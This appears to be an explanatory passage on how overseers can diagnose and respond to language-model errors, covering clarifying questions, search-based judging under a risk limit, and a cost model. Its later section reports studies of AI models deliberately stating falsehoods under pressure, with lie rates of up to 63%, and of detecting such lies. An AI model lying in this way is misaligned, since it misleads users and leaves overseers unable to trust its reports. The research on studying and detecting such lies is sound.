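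Avoiding a wrong answer is still useful, but the models were much worse at deciding between abstaining and asking. Depending on the model, 55–64% of the questions they chose to clarify were ambiguous, compared with 52–55% of those they answered directly. Sometimes a model didn't know the answer but responded as if the question were ambiguous. When the ten answers named different actors for the same film role, for example, it might ask about adaptations that didn't exist.

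According to Baan and colleagues, a clarifying question is worthwhile if a direct answer would be wrong, the user can provide the clarification, the model needs it, and the model can then answer correctly. The last condition often wasn't met in their tests.

### Deciding when to clarify

Disagreement between different models can also suggest that a request is unclear. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses this disagreement to train a model to ask clarifying questions. Five models answer each request, and the method groups their answers by meaning and computes the entropy. An entropy of at least 0.45 counts as a reason to ask. A separate model judges whether the request lacks essential information, and another resolves any conflict between the two signals.

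To choose what to ask, the method generates three clarifying questions, simulates the user's reply to each, and has the five models answer again. It keeps the question with the largest

information gain = entropy before the reply − entropy after the reply

The entropy signal has the same weakness as belief-augmented generation. The entropy is already 0.50 when four of the five models agree, so the threshold flags any disagreement. Models with different training cutoffs might name different PSG coaches even though the question is clear.

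The second signal should catch some of these cases. On CLAMBER, a test set of clear and ambiguous requests, a model trained on labels from entropy alone was right 49% of the time about whether to ask. With both signals the figure was 62%, and a further stage of training raised it to 65%.

Across three test sets, the final 8-billion-parameter model was right about whether to ask on 65–87% of requests, compared with 53–83% for an untrained Qwen3 8B. It scored at most 3 percentage points below ClariLM, an earlier method, and sometimes slightly above it, with about a twelfth of the training data. These scores don't measure how often asking improved the final answer.

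### Searching under a risk limit

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, built a system that limits how often its verdicts are wrong. A judge model first uses its own knowledge to decide whether another model's answer is correct. The system accepts this verdict if its entropy is at most *t*₁. Otherwise, the judge reads the top three results of a web search and decides again. The system accepts the new verdict if its entropy is at most *t*₂. If not, it abstains and flags the case for a person.

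To set the two thresholds, the researchers use questions with known answers. For each pair of thresholds, they count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then calculate an upper limit on the true error rate with 95% confidence. With no errors in 100 verdicts, for example, the limit is the rate *R* that satisfies

(1 − *R*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

or about 3%. They choose the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this limit below the risk the user has set. Strictly, their proof covers thresholds fixed in advance, and trying many pairs weakens the guarantee. They also report a more conservative version that corrects for this. In the main tests, the average error rate stayed at or below the chosen limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset.

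Search greatly increased the share of cases the judges could decide. These are the results with a 20% limit on errors:

| Judge | Answers to judge | Decided without search | Decided with search if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B on Google searches | 7% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B on multi-step questions | 40% | 85% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B on PopQA | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B on Google searches | 22% | 47% |

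A 20% error rate is high for many uses. With the error rate limited to 5%, the judges decided at most 21% of the trivia cases and 1% of the Google searches.

Search increased the judge's uncertainty on 14–29% of items. The second threshold is useful in these cases because it lets the system abstain when the search results haven't resolved the question, instead of accepting every verdict after a search.

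The table compares the system with a judge that never searches, so it doesn't show that choosing when to search is more accurate than always searching. Choosing does save effort, since Qwen3 14B settled about 45% of trivia cases without a search at the 20% limit. But the system reacts to uncertainty without identifying its cause, and a confident misreading would pass the first threshold.

### When diagnosis is worth the cost

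Suppose an overseer finds that an answer is false and must choose one response. The numbers in this example are invented. The last four columns give each response a penalty in points, which includes the effort it takes and the expected harm if the next answer is also wrong.

| Actual cause | Share of errors | Search | Clarify | Rephrase or think | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or outdated fact that a search can find | 50% | 2 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
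| Misreading | 20% | 9 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Recall failure | 20% | 2 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Confabulation about a fact that no source has | 10% | 8 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

If the overseer always searches, the average cost is

0.5 · 2 + 0.2 · 9 + 0.2 · 2 + 0.1 · 8 = 4.0

With a perfect diagnosis, the overseer would pick the cheapest response in each row, for an average of 2.1. Now suppose that diagnosis costs 0.5 points and is right with probability *a*. When it is wrong, it names each of the other three causes equally often, and the response it leads to costs 7.3 points on average. An overseer who always follows the diagnosis therefore pays

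2.1*a* + 7.3(1 − *a*) + 0.5

This equals 4.0 when *a* is about 0.73. If the diagnosis is less accurate than 73%, always searching is cheaper.

An overseer who knows how often the diagnosis is wrong can choose a better response by weighing every possible cause. The next table shows the expected losses after each of two diagnoses, both 70% accurate.

| Diagnosis | Missing or outdated | Misreading | Recall failure | No source | Search | Clarify | Rephrase or think | Abstain |
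|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | 23% | 64% | 9% | 5% | 6.7 | **4.6** | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| Recall failure | 23% | 9% | 64% | 5% | **2.9** | 8.4 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

After a diagnosis of recall failure, searching is still the best response because it works nearly as well as rephrasing if the diagnosis is right, and much better if the fact is missing. Choosing the best response each time lowers the required accuracy from 73% to about 69%.

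The case for a uniform response is stronger when misreadings are rare. If they caused 5% of errors instead of 20%, and missing facts made up the difference, the penalty for always searching would be 2.95 points. A diagnosis that the overseer always followed would then have to be 93% accurate to do better. Taken at face value, Yang, Deen and colleagues' results suggest that misreading contributed to only about 5% of wrong answers to the factual questions they studied. Current diagnostic methods are also weak. At best, Simhi and colleagues' classifier was close to 80% accurate at distinguishing just two types of error.

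Search also helps with several causes at once. In Hu and colleagues' study, supplying the facts prevented almost all errors, including those on facts the models already knew. A fixed rule is also easier to audit, and it keeps the model from choosing the wrong response.

The main drawback of always searching is that the model may give a well-sourced answer to the wrong question. An overseer could reduce this risk by searching every time and asking the user what they meant only when the sources support different answers to different readings of the question. The overseer wouldn't need to diagnose what information the model's weights hold, but would miss a misreading that affects what is searched for.

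### Deliberate falsehood

None of these responses suits a model that has the right fact, understands the question and deliberately gives a false answer. Searching would return a fact it already has, and it could also mislead by asking clarifying questions or abstaining. Lying is the most serious alternative to an ordinary error because an overseer would need to check the model's other answers against independent sources and limit what it can do without review.

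*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model makes to get someone to accept it as true. *Telling FIBS* (2026) aims to detect a broader category, the "knowing falsehood", which requires only that the model believes its statement is false. Even this is hard to establish, because researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly.

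Ren and colleagues inferred a model's belief from consistent answers to neutral questions. They wrote 1,500 scenarios that give a model a reason to state a particular falsehood, for example in a press statement. They then asked about the same fact three times without pressure, and added two indirect questions when the fact had a yes-or-no answer. If the model's neutral answers were inconsistent, they treated it as having no belief, so its statement could not count as a lie.

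Among ten prominent models, the share of scenarios that produced lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were less honest (−0.60), so ignorance can't explain the lies. An automated judge classified the statements, and its labels matched manual ones 86% of the time.

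However, the study doesn't test for intent, which Ren and colleagues say they built into the scenarios. Simhi and colleagues used the same basic pattern, a right answer to a neutral prompt and a wrong one to a different prompt, to identify errors on known facts, and those errors occurred even when the models had no apparent reason to deceive.

Ordinary failures may also be far more common than lies. In tests by Simhi and colleagues, models got at least 4% of known facts wrong under ordinary prompts. If a model lied about one known fact in a thousand, lies would make up at most 2.5% of its errors on known facts. Showing that the model had stored the fact would rule out ignorance, but recall failure would still be a more likely explanation than lying.

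Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception without any pressure in the prompt. They gave 16 models lists of invented people who could contact one another and asked whether the first person could reach the last. In half of the comparison the chain was complete, and in the other half one link was missing. The first of their two scores measures a preference for one conclusion:

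*ρ* = ln[*P*(right | complete chain) / *P*(right | broken chain)]

The first score is the average of the scores for the original question and a reversed one ("cannot contact"), which cancels out any preference the model has for answering "yes" or "no". A model that is right on 90% of complete chains and 30% of broken ones, under both wordings, scores ln 3, or about 1.10. The second score, *δ*, measures how often a model is wrong about a long broken chain but right about a shorter section with the same missing link.

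Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither score alone proves deception. A high *ρ* could come from a systematic mistake, and a high *δ* could mean that the longer question was too hard. They argue that high values of both are strong evidence of deception, and found that the two scores rose together as the chains got longer.

The same result could have an innocent explanation. Suppose a model loses track of long chains and then assumes that the people are connected. It will be right about complete chains, wrong about broken ones, and right about short sections it can follow. Both scores will be high, and reversing the question won't help, because the model is assuming a connection, not favoring the word "yes". The increase with length fits this explanation well.

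In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states formed distinct groups for truths, ordinary errors and lies. They also chose questions that the model usually answered correctly but almost always answered falsely when told to lie. When they switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads and told it to lie, its rate of false answers fell to about its ordinary error rate.

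This shows which parts of the model carry out an instruction to lie, but the intention came from the prompt. A detector built from these states could be detecting the instruction, which would be absent if a model lied for another reason. The same heads might have little to do with false answers in an ordinary conversation.

Changing the incentive while keeping the fact and the question the same would give better evidence of intent. If a model understates a figure when a low number helps it reach a goal and overstates it when a high number does, a simple recall failure is unlikely. Putting the true figure in the prompt would also help, because the model would no longer need to recall it. *Telling FIBS* treats a similar case, where a tool has returned the true statement, as evidence that the model believes that statement. Even then, the model might have overlooked the figure, or it might be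 playing a role that the prompt seemed to request.

### Reporting errors by cause

Overall error rates do little to help an overseer choose a response. Ren and colleagues criticise developers for treating tests of accuracy as tests of honesty, and cite a definition that Anthropic used in 2023. By that standard, a model can appear more honest simply because it has learned more facts.

Researchers often group different kinds of error together as well. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had led papers on hallucination, and 19 ranked the availability of knowledge as its most important dimension. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Combining the two can make a detector look better than it is. The uncertainty-based detectors in the study gave their highest average scores to questions where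 the model had expressed doubt, and readers can notice errors most easily in those cases without a detector.

Developers could report these categories separately in a system card, the document that describes a new model's behaviour and risks. For a fixed set of questions, they could report how often the model abstained, how many of its errors disappeared after about ten rephrasings, and how many remained. Separate results for ambiguous questions and for facts that changed after the training cutoff would help show when to clarify and when to search. The rephrasing test would add little work, since developers would need to run it only on the questions the model got wrong.
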